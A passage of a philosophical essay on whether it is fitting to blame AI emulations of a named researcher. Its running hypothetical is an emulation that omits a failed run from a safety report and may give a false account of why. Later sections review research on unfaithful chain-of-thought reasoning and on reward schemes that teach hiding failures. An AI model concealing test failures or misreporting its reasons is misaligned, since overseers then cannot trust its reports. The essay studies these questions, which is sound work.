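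Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that discrimination by machines causes less outrage because people may suspect a person of discriminating on purpose but do not suspect a machine in the same way. This would also explain why results from crashes, which hardly anyone causes on purpose, do not carry over to discrimination.

A theory of blame by Malle and colleagues may help explain the blame people assign when driver and car fail together. It holds that people judging an unintended harm ask whether someone caused it, whether she was obliged to prevent it and whether she could have. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the victims, companies and users in their four cases. When a juror thought two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of the obligation or ability to prevent it received at least as much fault as the other in 84 percent of pairs, compared with 58 percent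 when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. The theory was much worse at predicting that two parties with the same obligation and ability would receive similar amounts. If the theory also holds for drivers, the driver of a partly automated car gets more of the blame because watching the road was her job. It does not explain why a car on its own gets more blame than a person on her own.

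These findings suggest that the laboratory's reaction to the missing run would depend on how it had arranged the work. If one of Ana's colleagues had read the emulation's report and signed it, that colleague would be in the driver's position, and people might well blame her more than the emulation. If the emulation had worked overnight and nobody had read the report before release, people would probably put more of the blame on the emulation. They would also probably react more strongly if they thought it had hidden the run deliberately than if they thought it had mis-sorted a file.

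### Does blame depend on seeing a mind?

People may blame machines because they see something like a mind in them. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, such as the capacity to plan and control oneself, from experience, such as the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. Bonnefon and colleagues think people may direct anger, blame and the wish to punish at machines because machines seem autonomous enough to deserve it. They add that this looks bizarre from a rational point of view, since anger and punishment mean nothing to a machine. If perceived autonomy is the explanation, an emulation that talks and reasons like Ana should attract more blame than a spreadsheet with the same error.

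The mock-juror study gives this idea little support. At the end, the jurors rated the agency and experience of the AI systems they use in daily life. These ratings correlated with the fault they had assigned to the AI systems in the stories at 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience. Both figures are compatible with no relationship, and the data rule out a correlation above 0.30.

But the jurors were rating their own chatbots, not the system that deleted a shop's records. Someone might think her chatbot has no mind and still think that a system made a choice when it decided by itself what to delete. Two-thirds of the jurors also gave the lowest rating on both questions about experience, which left little variation that could correlate with blame. The study counts against the idea that some people blame AI because they are generally inclined to see minds in it, but we can't tell from it whether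 making a particular system more like a person would make people blame it more.

### Anger at a partner who keeps the money

Betrayal is harder to study with stories than blame is, because people who read about a system have not relied on it. In a trust game, people put their own money at risk. *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018) reports a trust game with 387 participants, mostly undergraduates. An investor received $10 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to return.

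Some investors had a human partner. Others had a "robot", a computer program that chose at random from the amounts human partners had returned after receiving the same sum. For some of these investors, any money the robot kept went to another participant who made no decisions, and for the rest it went to nobody. The robot therefore copied how human partners behaved in general, but not how any particular person behaved.

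Investors sent similar amounts on average in all three versions, between $6.01 and $6.18. Afterwards they rated the strength of twenty emotions on a five-point scale. Losing money made people angrier in every version, but anger rose more steeply with the size of the loss when the partner was human. For each standard deviation increase in the loss, anger rose by 0.60 standard deviations with a human partner, 0.42 with a robot whose takings went to another participant, and 0.28 with a robot whose takings went to nobody. Frustration, which Schniter and colleagues treat as a response to missing a goal rather than to another person, did not differ reliably between the versions.

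People can therefore be angry at a machine that takes their money, though less so than at a person who does the same. The study is weaker evidence about betrayal, which was not one of the emotions analysed. Average anger stayed low, below 2 out of 5, so the difference between machine and person is in how anger changes with a loss, not in how angry the typical investor was.

The comparison also has a weakness, because a human partner who returned nothing went home with the money, while the robot gained nothing by keeping it. Some of the extra anger at human partners may therefore have been anger at their greed. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) raise the related worry about all such games that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. If an emulation dropped a failed run to meet the laboratory's release date,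 people might be less angry with it than with Ana simply because it had no salary or bonus at stake.

Schniter and colleagues infer from this difference that partnerships in which one side only sometimes repays the other may last longer when that side is a robot, because a robot provokes less anger. This could be a disadvantage for the laboratory. Ana's colleagues would take her off safety assessments if they were angry with her, but if they were only mildly irritated with her emulation, someone might just fix the file and start the next job.

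### Avoiding betrayal in advance

Economists have also looked for fear of betrayal in the choices people make before anything has gone wrong. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues offered people in six countries either a gamble that depended on another person's choice or one with the same payoffs and odds that depended on chance. They asked participants how likely the good outcome would have to be for them to take the gamble. People generally demanded better odds when the risk came from another person, which Bohnet and colleagues attributed to betrayal aversion, a dislike of being betrayed in addition to the dislike of losing.

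Kormylo (2023), in *A Jagged Little Pill*, tested whether people have the same aversion to algorithms. In the study, 275 online participants played forty rounds of an investment game for real money. In each round they could invest for themselves or leave the decision to an adviser. For about half of them, the adviser was an algorithm. For the rest, it was Brandon, a business student they met on a video call. The same formula produced the advice in both cases, and Brandon only submitted it. After ten rounds, some participants learned that their adviser's interests did not quite match theirs and that the adviser would occasionally over-invest without good reason. Others learned only that the adviser would occasionally make an accidental error.

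The warning of betrayal reduced the use of the human adviser by 16 percent but had no such effect on the use of the algorithm. Kormylo had expected people to avoid treacherous algorithms too, though less strongly, because earlier research had found that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, the published version of the study, reports that people who faced possible betrayal by the human adviser also earned 20 percent less afterwards because they turned down good advice, while those with the algorithm earned no less.

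Ignoring the risk of betrayal was profitable in this experiment, because the adviser was better than the participants even though it sometimes over-invested. The same indifference would be dangerous where an adviser's conflict of interest mattered. A laboratory that would hesitate to assign a safety assessment to a researcher with a stake in the result might not hesitate to assign it to an emulation with the same bias. The participants seem to have relied on the algorithm without the readiness to feel betrayed that Holton thinks trust requires, although a person can be ready to feel betrayed and still take the advice.

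The results of a more recent trust game match Kormylo's on conduct and Schniter and colleagues' on anger. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, paired people with either a human or a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities. Participants trusted the human less than the machine, even after the researchers allowed for participants' beliefs about what the partner would do and their attitudes to uncertain odds. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger in participants deciding whether to trust a human. Nobody had lost anything yet, so the anger can only have been at the prospect of being cheated. It is unclear why these participants trusted humans less when Schniter and colleagues' investors sent humans and robots the same amounts.

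### A machine that seems to be someone

The machines in these games were very unlike colleagues. One picked a number from a list and another applied a formula. None of them could make a promise, explain itself or apologise, and none had worked with the participants before. Ana's emulation would do at least some of these things the way Ana does, so people might react to it more as they did to Brandon than as they did to the algorithm.

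INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* presents predictions from a theoretical model but reports no experiment that tests them. The model predicts that the more an AI system seems able to think, plan and act for itself, the more betrayed people will feel when it fails them, and the more they will dread this beforehand. Giving a system a name, a gender and a voice might therefore make people trust it less, even if it also made the system seem capable and kind. The model also predicts that people will judge a system with little apparent agency by its designer and one with a lot of apparent agency by its own conduct: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." An emulation of a respected colleague would appear to have a lot of agency, so people might blame it for the missing run and overlook the laboratory that built it and put it to work.

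People do at least talk about AI as if it could be trusted. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They also describe a study in which people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, yet changed their minds about as much after hearing from either. Surveys may therefore be a poor guide to how much colleagues rely on an emulation, and asking them to imagine a betrayal may not reveal how they would feel after a real one.

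None of these experiments presents the machine as a copy of a named person. The closest case is the fake kidnapping in the mock-juror study, where an AI tool imitates an influencer's voice. She is a victim in that case, and the copy of her is a recording that makes no decisions. Still, the researchers wrote the case so that her own videos, which had made the cloning possible, counted as one of the causes of the harm, and jurors could assign some of the fault to her family. If people can blame someone merely because a machine has copied her voice, they might also blame Ana when a machine that copies her judgement leaves out a test run, even though she never saw the report.

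A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could give people the same faulty safety report, but tell some that it came from Ana, others that it came from an emulation of Ana, and others that it came from an unnamed AI system. They could then measure anger, betrayal and the wish to punish separately, and include Ana as an option when asking who is to blame for the emulation's report. Strangers could take part, but the most informative participants would be people who had worked with Ana and already acted on her emulation's reports.

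## Would it be fitting to blame an emulation?

People do blame machines, but their blame may not be fitting. An emotion is fitting when its object has the features that the emotion represents it as having. Fear fits a venomous snake but not a harmless one, though a hiker may stay frightened after learning that the snake is harmless. On Strawson's account, resentment represents someone as having shown ill will or too little regard. It would fit Ana's emulation only if leaving out the failed run showed too little regard for the people who relied on the report.

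Strawson describes two ways resentment can be out of place. Sometimes a person has an excuse, for example because she did not know or somebody pushed her. We could still resent her for other things, but not for this. At other times the agent is exempt, as a baby who throws food is, because we cannot fittingly make moral demands of it at all.

### Excuses for the missing run

The man who treads on your hand by accident has an excuse, but an excuse doesn't always remove every moral feeling. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2022) uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but we would expect him to feel terrible and perhaps to try to console the family.

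If Ana had written the report, her colleagues would first look for excuses, and they can do the same for her emulation. Perhaps the software that collects test records skipped the failed run, so the emulation never saw it. Or perhaps an engineer had set a rule that deletes any run shorter than an hour, and this one crashed after forty minutes. The first excuse is ignorance, and the second is similar to having been pushed. Neither omission would show disregard for the laboratory.

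Ignorance that comes from carelessness is a poor excuse. If the records ran from 1 to 40 with number 17 missing, Ana should have noticed the gap and asked about it, and her colleagues could resent her for not bothering. They could hold the emulation to the same standard if it is the kind of thing they can resent. If the emulation read the record, recognised a real failure and left it out so that the system would pass, it has no excuse. To know which of these happened, the engineers need to know the emulation's reasons, but the reasons it states may not be the ones it acted on.

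People offer excuses only for someone they might otherwise blame. An engineer who says that a sensor "didn't see" an obstacle is locating a fault, not excusing the sensor. When he says that the emulation never saw run 17, he might be locating a fault or excusing the emulation. People can therefore ask in the usual way whether the emulation had an excuse, without settling whether anyone could resent it if it turned out to have none.

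### The case for exempting AI

Strawson's exempt agents include young children, people with severe mental illness, people acting under post-hypnotic suggestion, and people whose minds others have systematically perverted. An exempt agent can do harm on purpose, so even if the emulation left the run out deliberately, that alone would not make resentment fitting.

Tollon argues that existing AI systems are exempt and that the objective stance towards them is the right one. He compares them with psychopaths, whom he takes to be only partly exempt. We may decide that a psychopath cannot grasp why what he did was wrong, and so stop resenting him, but we still despise his character and expect him to give reasons. Tollon thinks AI systems are exempt in every sense of responsibility:

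- **Attributability.** We admire or disdain people for what they care about. An AI system cares about nothing, and if it stands for any values, they come from the people who designed and deployed it.
- **Answerability.** We judge how well people reason about what to do. A system can supply a technical explanation of its output, but an explanation only describes what happened inside it. It is not a justification, and Tollon holds that existing systems have no judgement to assess.
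- **Accountability.** Anger at a wrongdoer responds to her failure to take other people's interests into account. An AI system can't weigh interests in this way, and it can't take up the point of view of someone it has harmed.

Tollon accepts that machines make people angry. When his phone fails just as he is ordering discounted running shoes, he is angry because the failure has frustrated his plans, and that anger is reasonable enough. But anger at a person who has wronged you also involves a wish to confront them or take revenge on them, and it would be absurd to want revenge on a phone.

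Tollon's argument is persuasive for phones and for most of the AI in use when he wrote, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, but it is less persuasive for emulations. A trained emulation's values, if it has any, come mainly from Ana's record. Its developers chose whom to copy, but they may never have shared or even understood her standards for a safety test. A brain emulation would presumably weigh other people's interests as Ana does. Tollon limits his claims to existing systems and leaves open whether a future one could be conscious, so his conclusion about the AI of 2022 does not settle whether it would be fitting to blame either kind of emulation.

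### Does a party to moral demands need feelings?

Other philosophers who apply Strawson to machines have tried to say what a system would need to lose its exemption. One approach starts from Hieronymi's reading of Strawson, on which the capacities that make someone a full member of the moral community are the ones its members ordinarily have. Members can ordinarily feel resentment and gratitude, understand other people's resentment as a demand for better treatment, and respond to it. On this approach, a machine would be responsible if it really had these capacities and people were disposed to react to it as they do to one another.

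On this approach, whether an emulation can be blamed depends on whether it is weak or strong AI. A weak AI in this sense behaves like a person but has no inner life or will. It cannot show ill will, so resenting it is like resenting a coffee table for hurting your knee. A strong AI also behaves like a person but has an inner life, and if that includes the right emotions, it can be responsible. The number of instances makes no difference. Even if a laboratory has fifty weak AI instances of Ana's emulation and only ten human researchers, the instances are as exempt from blame as fifty children would be.

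This standard is clear, but the laboratory may be unable to apply it, because nobody can look inside an emulation and see whether it has a will. Supporters of the standard reply that we can't look inside our neighbours either, yet we hold them responsible. But our neighbours have the same kind of brain as we do and grew up in much the same way, which gives us reason to think that their anger and shame are like ours. That reason applies at least partly to a brain emulation, but not to a chatbot.

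Two other philosophers doubt that feeling matters so much. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they cannot feel. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that a sophisticated enough AI could be a proper object of reactive attitudes such as love even if it were not conscious. If they are right, an emulation without feelings might still be a fitting target of resentment, as long as its regard for people affected its decisions in the same way that Ana's affects hers. For example, it would weigh people's safety against the release date and change its plans when it noticed that they were at risk.

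To resent someone is also to demand a response, and they must be able to understand the demand and dispute or accept it. In *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams uses this point to describe a third stance, between the participant and objective stances. Williams resents LinkedIn for its stream of notifications and feels disturbed by ChatGPT much as one might by a con artist. These are reactions to the values a machine seems to express, so they go beyond managing it. But they do not make the machine responsible, because it cannot reason with us about the norms that bind us both, and Williams thinks ChatGPT can only play-act such an exchange.

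The laboratory could look for evidence that the emulation is doing more than play-acting. Suppose Ana's emulation argues that crashed runs should not count as failures, loses the argument and accepts the stricter rule. If it then applies the rule in later work, even when this delays a release it has been told to hurry, it would be doing much of what Williams asks of a participant. It would not be doing this if it conceded the point gracefully and then left out the next crashed run.

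### Blaming an emulation because it is useful

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, leaving aside whether the systems are blameworthy. They consider systems that are minimal agents, which have states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the ability to act on both. They argue that if blaming such a system serves enough of the valuable functions that blame serves between people, we have some reason to blame it, though other reasons may outweigh this one. They examine six functions of blame, and the result for several of them changes when the system is an emulation.

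The first is **retribution**, or giving the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges do not think that harming the guilty is good in itself. They also doubt that blame could harm an AI system, since present systems probably have no painful experiences. But if a brain emulation had Ana's feelings, her colleagues' contempt would hurt it as it would hurt her.

Blame can also **change behaviour**. A supervisor could review complaints about a system and adjust its priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. Altehenger and Menges think this could work better with machines than with people, because a well-designed system would not be weak-willed or respond to criticism by blaming someone else. But an emulation is supposed to behave like its original. If Ana gets defensive when colleagues criticise her, a faithful emulation of her will too, and training this out would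 make it a little less like her. An instance that starts each job afresh also won't learn from a reprimand unless somebody stores it.

A third function is to start a **conversation** about what happened and why it was wrong. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems can take part, since they cannot explain or justify what they did. But they point out that people still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who are dead and can't reply. The living learn from these conversations, and Ana's colleagues could learn in the same way from discussing the missing run. Unlike historians, they can also ask Ana whether she would ever have left it out.

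**Protest** does not need the wrongdoer's cooperation either. When a self-driving car puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety, pedestrians who protest are standing up for themselves, whether or not the car understands them. Blame also works as a **signal**, because someone who gets angry at a breach shows bystanders that she cares about the rule. In a laboratory, junior researchers who saw a hidden failure met only with a correction to the file might conclude that hiding failures was a minor matter.

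Finally, blame helps people to **manage relationships**. Altehenger and Menges draw on T. M. Scanlon's account, in which blaming someone means recognising that she has damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes to her accordingly. They imagine an AI system that replaces Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, and is supposed to put the staff plan first. When it starts to favour hunting for bargains online, the household stops relying on it and orders another. The laboratory could likewise stop assigning safety assessments to Ana's emulation. It should probably take every instance off the work, because they would all be likely to share whatever led one of them to drop the run.

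These arguments show that reacting to the missing run serves a purpose, but they are less convincing as reasons to direct the reaction at the emulation. The laboratory could protest, teach its junior staff and change its reliance on the emulation by publishing a report on what went wrong and who failed to check. Pedestrians angry at a car's priorities can direct their anger at the company that set them. The household's decision to order another butler is hard to distinguish from replacing a bad dishwasher.

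A further difficulty resembles Hieronymi's objection to deciding to trust. The value of sending a signal to junior staff may be a reason to act angry, but it is not evidence that the emulation disregarded anyone. Altehenger and Menges accept this distinction. They say blame is fully appropriate only when it is permissible overall, fitting and deserved, and they offer their argument as a reason to blame AI systems even if the systems are never blameworthy.

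Normally it is unfair to blame someone who is not blameworthy, because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges think this objection largely disappears for AI systems, which blame does not seem to hurt. A role-played emulation probably doesn't suffer when its users scold it, so they do it no wrong. The argument is weakest for a brain emulation, because blaming one would be most like blaming a person and might make it suffer a good deal. If it did suffer, its colleagues would have to be as careful not to blame it for something that was not its fault as they are with Ana.

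Altehenger and Menges also concede that blaming a machine can let the real culprit off. They reply that sometimes there is no other culprit, or the culprit is out of reach and a victim needs support at once. Someone who sees a robot waiter serve white customers first may have good reason to object on the spot. The laboratory is rarely in that position, because the people who chose the emulation, set its instructions and decided not to check the report work in the same building.

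### Whether blame is worth preserving

All of this assumes that blame is worth having, which Gogoshin (2024) questions in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*. Gogoshin surveys the benefits that philosophers claim for praise and blame and reduces them to two main ones: encouraging responsible behaviour, which prevents harm, and getting wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. Gogoshin argues that blame often serves these purposes badly. Research on substance abuse suggests that blame can make people less able to change. A driver who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a fine has learned to care about the fine, but not necessarily about pedestrians.

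Gogoshin takes the main alternative from the philosopher Bruce Waller, who describes a change at Toyota. Managers there once blamed and dismissed the worker responsible for a mistake, so workers hid their mistakes, and cars left the factory with several faults. Toyota later began to treat workers who reported problems as helping to improve the process, and looked for causes beyond the individual, after which quality rose sharply. Waller tells a similar story about air traffic control, where errors fell dramatically once controllers could report small ones without being treated as negligent.

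These examples are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of blame, since Toyota changed much else about how it made cars. Still, it is plausible that blame leads workers to hide problems, and something similar might happen with a machine that feels nothing. Suppose the laboratory gives an emulation a lower score whenever its report contains a failed run, because failed runs cause delays and angry meetings. Training on those scores would reward the emulation for leaving failures out, much as Toyota's managers taught workers to hide defects. Engineers who want honest reports should reward the emulation for disclosing failures, even those it caused.

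The no-blame approach suits honest mistakes better than concealment. Toyota's new system depended on workers telling managers about problems, so a worker who kept hiding them would have defeated it. If Ana had hidden the run, her colleagues could reasonably think that she had broken the agreement that made blame unnecessary. Gogoshin would still advise them to look for the pressures that led her to hide it, and they would learn more from that than from shouting at her. But they could do both, and because Gogoshin's argument is about whether resentment does any good, it gives them no reason to think that resenting her would be unfitting.

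### When an emulation says it is sorry

Suppose the engineers confront the emulation with the missing run. It replies that it is ashamed, that it knew nobody would check, and that it will write to everyone who used the report. Ana would have said much the same. From her, these words would show that she cared about the people she had misled, and might lead her colleagues to forgive her.

The emulation's apology is evidence that it cares only to the extent that an emulation that didn't care would be less likely to apologise. Suppose an emulation that cared about its colleagues would apologise like this 95 times out of 100. One that cared about nobody but had been trained to predict Ana's replies accurately would also apologise about 95 times out of 100, because Ana would. The apology should therefore leave the engineers exactly as unsure whether the emulation cares as they were before.

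The engineers would learn more from something that a caring emulation does and an uncaring one usually doesn't. For example, a caring emulation might own up to an error nobody had noticed 60 percent of the time, and an uncaring one only 20 percent. If the engineers had thought the two equally likely and then saw their emulation own up to such an error, they should think there is a 75 percent chance that it cares. But this gap exists only because the uncaring emulation predicts Ana badly when nobody is watching. The gap closes as its predictions improve, and an uncaring emulation that predicted her perfectly would always behave as if it cared.

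Developers also have a reason to train systems to apologise that is unrelated to regard. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites research in which people preferred robots that took the blame for a mistake to robots that blamed the user or the team. In another study it cites, men preferred voice assistants that apologised in a female voice to those that used a male one. If people in a laboratory found an emulation of Ana especially convincing when it was contrite, they might be responding to their expectations of women rather than to anything in the emulation.

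People learn to apologise too. Parents tell children to say sorry long before the children mean it, and Gogoshin notes that nobody can demand genuine remorse, even from adults. Ana's apology still matters because her colleagues have other reasons to believe she can feel sorry, including that she is human. For an emulation, those reasons would have to come from how its developers made it or what researchers find in its internal workings.

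Under a cautious rule from the study of octopuses, researchers should credit an animal with a humanlike capacity only when nothing else explains its behaviour. Some philosophers recommend the same rule for AI. A trained emulation of Ana could hardly ever meet this standard, because its training on her record always provides another explanation of its remorse. The rule would keep people from resenting a mere mimic, but it would also keep them from recognising that a trained emulation had come to care about its colleagues, if one ever did. A brain emulation could meet this standard more easily, because its remorse would come from a copy of the structure that produces Ana's.

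If an apology from a role-played emulation is poor evidence of regard, then a callous remark from it is poor evidence of contempt. The model may have produced the remark because the conversation had begun to resemble a story about a cynical researcher. It is therefore inconsistent to dismiss the apology as mimicry but resent the omission as a betrayal.

### A character that somebody else chose

Even an emulation that really did care too little about its colleagues could still argue that it is not to blame, because it did not choose the character its developers gave it. Philosophers have debated this defence for decades, using invented cases in which someone's character comes from an unusual source.

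In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he secretly hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up wanting nothing more than to do philosophy, and she approves of the change. The two now have the same values, but according to Mele, only Ann holds them autonomously. If he is right, responsibility for acting on one's values depends partly on how one came to have them. Harry Frankfurt disagreed, holding that if manipulators give someone a new character and she acts wholeheartedly on it, she is responsible for what she does.

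Michael McKenna (2004) described a stranger case. Suzie Normal is an ordinary adult. Suzie Instant is exactly like her, but a god created her a moment ago with memories of a childhood that never happened. If Suzie Normal is to blame for doing something cruel, it is hard to see why Suzie Instant would not be to blame for doing the same thing from the same motives. Suzie Instant has no history, so if she is responsible, an agent can be responsible without having lived through the formation of their character.

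The brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, whereas Suzie Instant had none to override. A brain emulation of Ana would be very like Suzie Instant, since it would start its first day remembering a career that someone else had lived. A trained emulation could resemble either woman, depending on what its developers started with. An untrained network would have no values to override. Training a commercial model with settled tendencies to become Ana would be closer to what the dean did to Beth, but only if those tendencies amounted to values of the model's own.

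Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for the broader conclusion that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, meaning simply for having knowingly done wrong, apart from any good that blaming them would do. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he imagines a man called Plum, who kills for selfish reasons after neuroscientists have arranged for him to reason selfishly. Most people feel that Plum does not deserve blame. In the next version, the neuroscientists program Plum only at the start of his life. In the third, his community instils the selfishness by strict training, and in the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no step at which Plum becomes blameworthy, and concludes that the ordinary Plum doesn't deserve blame either. Someone who finds this hard to accept can start from the view that the ordinary Plum is to blame and,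 since no step makes a difference, conclude that the first Plum was to blame too.

Either way, Pereboom's cases make it hard to excuse an emulation merely because others shaped it. Ana's parents and teachers shaped her too, and she did not choose them. According to Gogoshin, Daniel Dennett thinks societies do well not to inquire too closely into how far people have made themselves, because holding adults responsible, within limits, leads them to behave more responsibly. That policy is sensible for human adults, who nearly all learn to respond to blame despite their different upbringings. It is less sensible for emulations, whose developers can produce a different character from one day to the next. A society that ignored where an emulation's character came from would also ignore the people who chose it.

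The more plausible historical condition requires only that an agent has had a chance to examine and change the values it acts on. Ana has had decades to do this. An emulation that had worked for a year, argued with colleagues and revised some of its habits would have had some chance, but an instance that began an hour ago would have had almost none. Under this condition, the laboratory could have more reason to blame an old emulation than a new one for the same omission, and it could never fully blame an instance that loses everything it has learned at the end of each job.

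More than one person can also be answerable for a character. If the developers trained Ana's emulation to value the release date above the truth, they are to blame for that, even if the emulation is also to blame for acting on it. If Ana would never have left out the run, the copying went wrong, and nobody learns anything about her from the omission. If the emulation left it out because Ana herself tends to explain away awkward results, her colleagues may think less of her judgement, but they still can't blame her for a report she did not write.

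### What follows for each kind of emulation

It would be fitting to blame a faithful **brain emulation** if it had no excuse. It would understand what it had done and what its colleagues were demanding, and it would have as much or as little concern for them as Ana has. This assumes that copying the working structure of a brain also copies whatever makes a person a fitting target of resentment. Anyone who thinks that a fitting target must have feelings, and that software cannot have them, should treat the copy as exempt. If the modest historical condition is right, the copy should be blamed less in its first days than after a year.

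Blaming a **trained emulation** would not be fitting on the evidence a laboratory is likely to have. Its conduct and apologies could come from regard for its colleagues or from accurate predictions of someone who has that regard, and the better the training has worked, the harder it is to tell which by watching it. This conclusion assumes that predicting a caring person is not in itself caring. If researchers found that the emulation's decisions really depended on how they would affect other people, and Antill is right that consciousness is unnecessary, the laboratory would have grounds to resent it for leaving out the run.

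Blaming a **role-played emulation** would be a mistake, assuming the character is not a separate agent from the model. "Ana" is a part the model plays while instructed to, and the part has no will to be good or bad. The model might still be open to blame if it showed the same disregard for its users whichever person it played, and if it had the capacities needed to be a fitting target of resentment. The laboratory's complaint would then be against the model, not Ana's emulation.

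## Can an emulation be made to explain itself?

If Ana had left a failed run out of a safety report, her colleagues would first ask her why. Smith bases her account of responsibility on that question. On her view, people are answerable for whatever reflects their evaluative judgements, meaning their sense of what counts as a reason for what. This includes beliefs and emotions as well as choices, and even many unintended omissions, because what someone fails to notice often depends on what she thinks is important. If Ana overlooked run 17 because failed runs no longer seemed worth a second look, her colleagues could fairly ask her to defend that judgement, even though she never decided to leave the run out.

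Smith, in *Deep Responsibility*, describes answering as giving one's "justificatory reasons". Ana is answerable if she had such reasons and others can reasonably expect her to defend them, even if she didn't think about them at the time and doesn't remember them now. She can also be sincere but mistaken about what her reasons were. Smith describes someone with egalitarian convictions who still treats a job applicant's race as a reason not to hire her, and who is answerable for doing so.

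In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) defends Smith by arguing that someone can be answerable without having an answer. A petty thief, asked why he stole something, says that he just felt like it. He offers no justification, but he accepts the question, which he would reject if he believed the thing was his. Hubbs points out that people ask "Why?" either to get information or to demand that someone defend or disavow what he did. The thief cannot defend the theft, but he can disavow it by admitting that it was wrong. A puppy that destroys a couch can do neither. Its owner can scold and train it, but it makes no sense to demand that it justify itself.

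Ana's emulation seems unlike the puppy, because it will answer the question at length and probably rather well. But it is hard to know what such an answer is worth.

### Three things an answer can be

Suppose the engineers ask why run 17 is missing, and the emulation writes, "The temperature sensor drifted during that run, so the result wasn't evidence about the system either way. I stand by the pass." Ana has excluded runs for sensor drift before, and the reply sounds just like her.

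The reply contains a justification, a reason that would make it acceptable to leave the run out. The engineers can judge the justification by reading the sensor log, regardless of who wrote the reply. The reply also reports why the emulation left the run out. That report could be false even if the justification is good, since the sensor may have drifted but the emulation may have dropped the run because of the release date. The last sentence of the reply is a commitment. Someone who stands by a claim accepts that others may raise objections, and that she must then defend the claim or withdraw it.

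With Ana, the three usually occur together, so nobody has to separate them. A trained emulation can supply the justification without the other two, because it writes what Ana would say about a missing run. Suppose it dropped run 17 because the file came at the end of a batch too long for the model to process at once. Nothing like that has happened to Ana, so her record contains no such explanation. The emulation will blame the sensor, or perhaps an oversight, because those are the explanations Ana gives.

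A role-played emulation has the same problem and less of Ana's record to work from. A faithful brain emulation's explanations should be about as accurate as hers, since they would come from a copy of the same mechanism.

The word "account" has long covered both justifications and records. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes two historical traditions. An estate's steward kept accounts that an auditor could check against clear standards. Politicians gave "legitimating tales", which an assembly judged by whether it found them persuasive. An engineer who accepts the story about the sensor because it is the sort of thing Ana would say is judging a safety report by its persuasiveness, as the assembly did.

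### Do models mention what moved them?

Many current models, called reasoning models, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. To test that, they have to know of an influence beforehand, so they usually plant one. Turpin and colleagues did this before reasoning models existed, by adding biasing features to prompts. The models followed the bias but didn't mention it when they explained their answers.

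Young (*Lie to Me*, 2026) ran a much larger test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some in graduate-level science, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs in all. One kind of hint stated which answer somebody else favoured, and another gave information from an unethical source. Young then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where it had changed the answer.

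The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. In an earlier test of the same design, Chen and others (2025) found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. So some newer models do far better than those two did, but not all of them.

The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged only 53.9 percent of hints about what somebody else thought. A laboratory should worry about this figure in particular, because the emulation will usually know what result its colleagues hope for.

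Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only about 28.6 percent of their answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. That may be too strong, since answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the working, and a keyword shows only that the notes mentioned the hint. Either way, engineers who want to know why run 17 is missing should read the emulation's notes before its report.

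These percentages are less exact than they look. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points, and on hints about other people's opinions, agreement between methods was at one point barely better than chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper that used similar hints on small models, makes a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection has some merit. If a colleague's remark made Ana suspect a flaw and she then found it herself, her written proof of the flaw would be honest even if it didn't mention the remark. The objection is weaker when the unmentioned influence alone led to the decision, as the release date would have if it was why the emulation dropped the run.

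Similar problems also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models answering ordinary questions showed systematic biases that their reasoning never mentioned, and sometimes used plainly illogical steps to make a problem easier. Reasoning models did better than others but still showed both problems.

Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Young also cites Chen and others, who found that when training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, the models exploited it more but still mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. If a laboratory rewarded an emulation for safety reports that were accepted without trouble, the emulation might leave out failures and never mention why.

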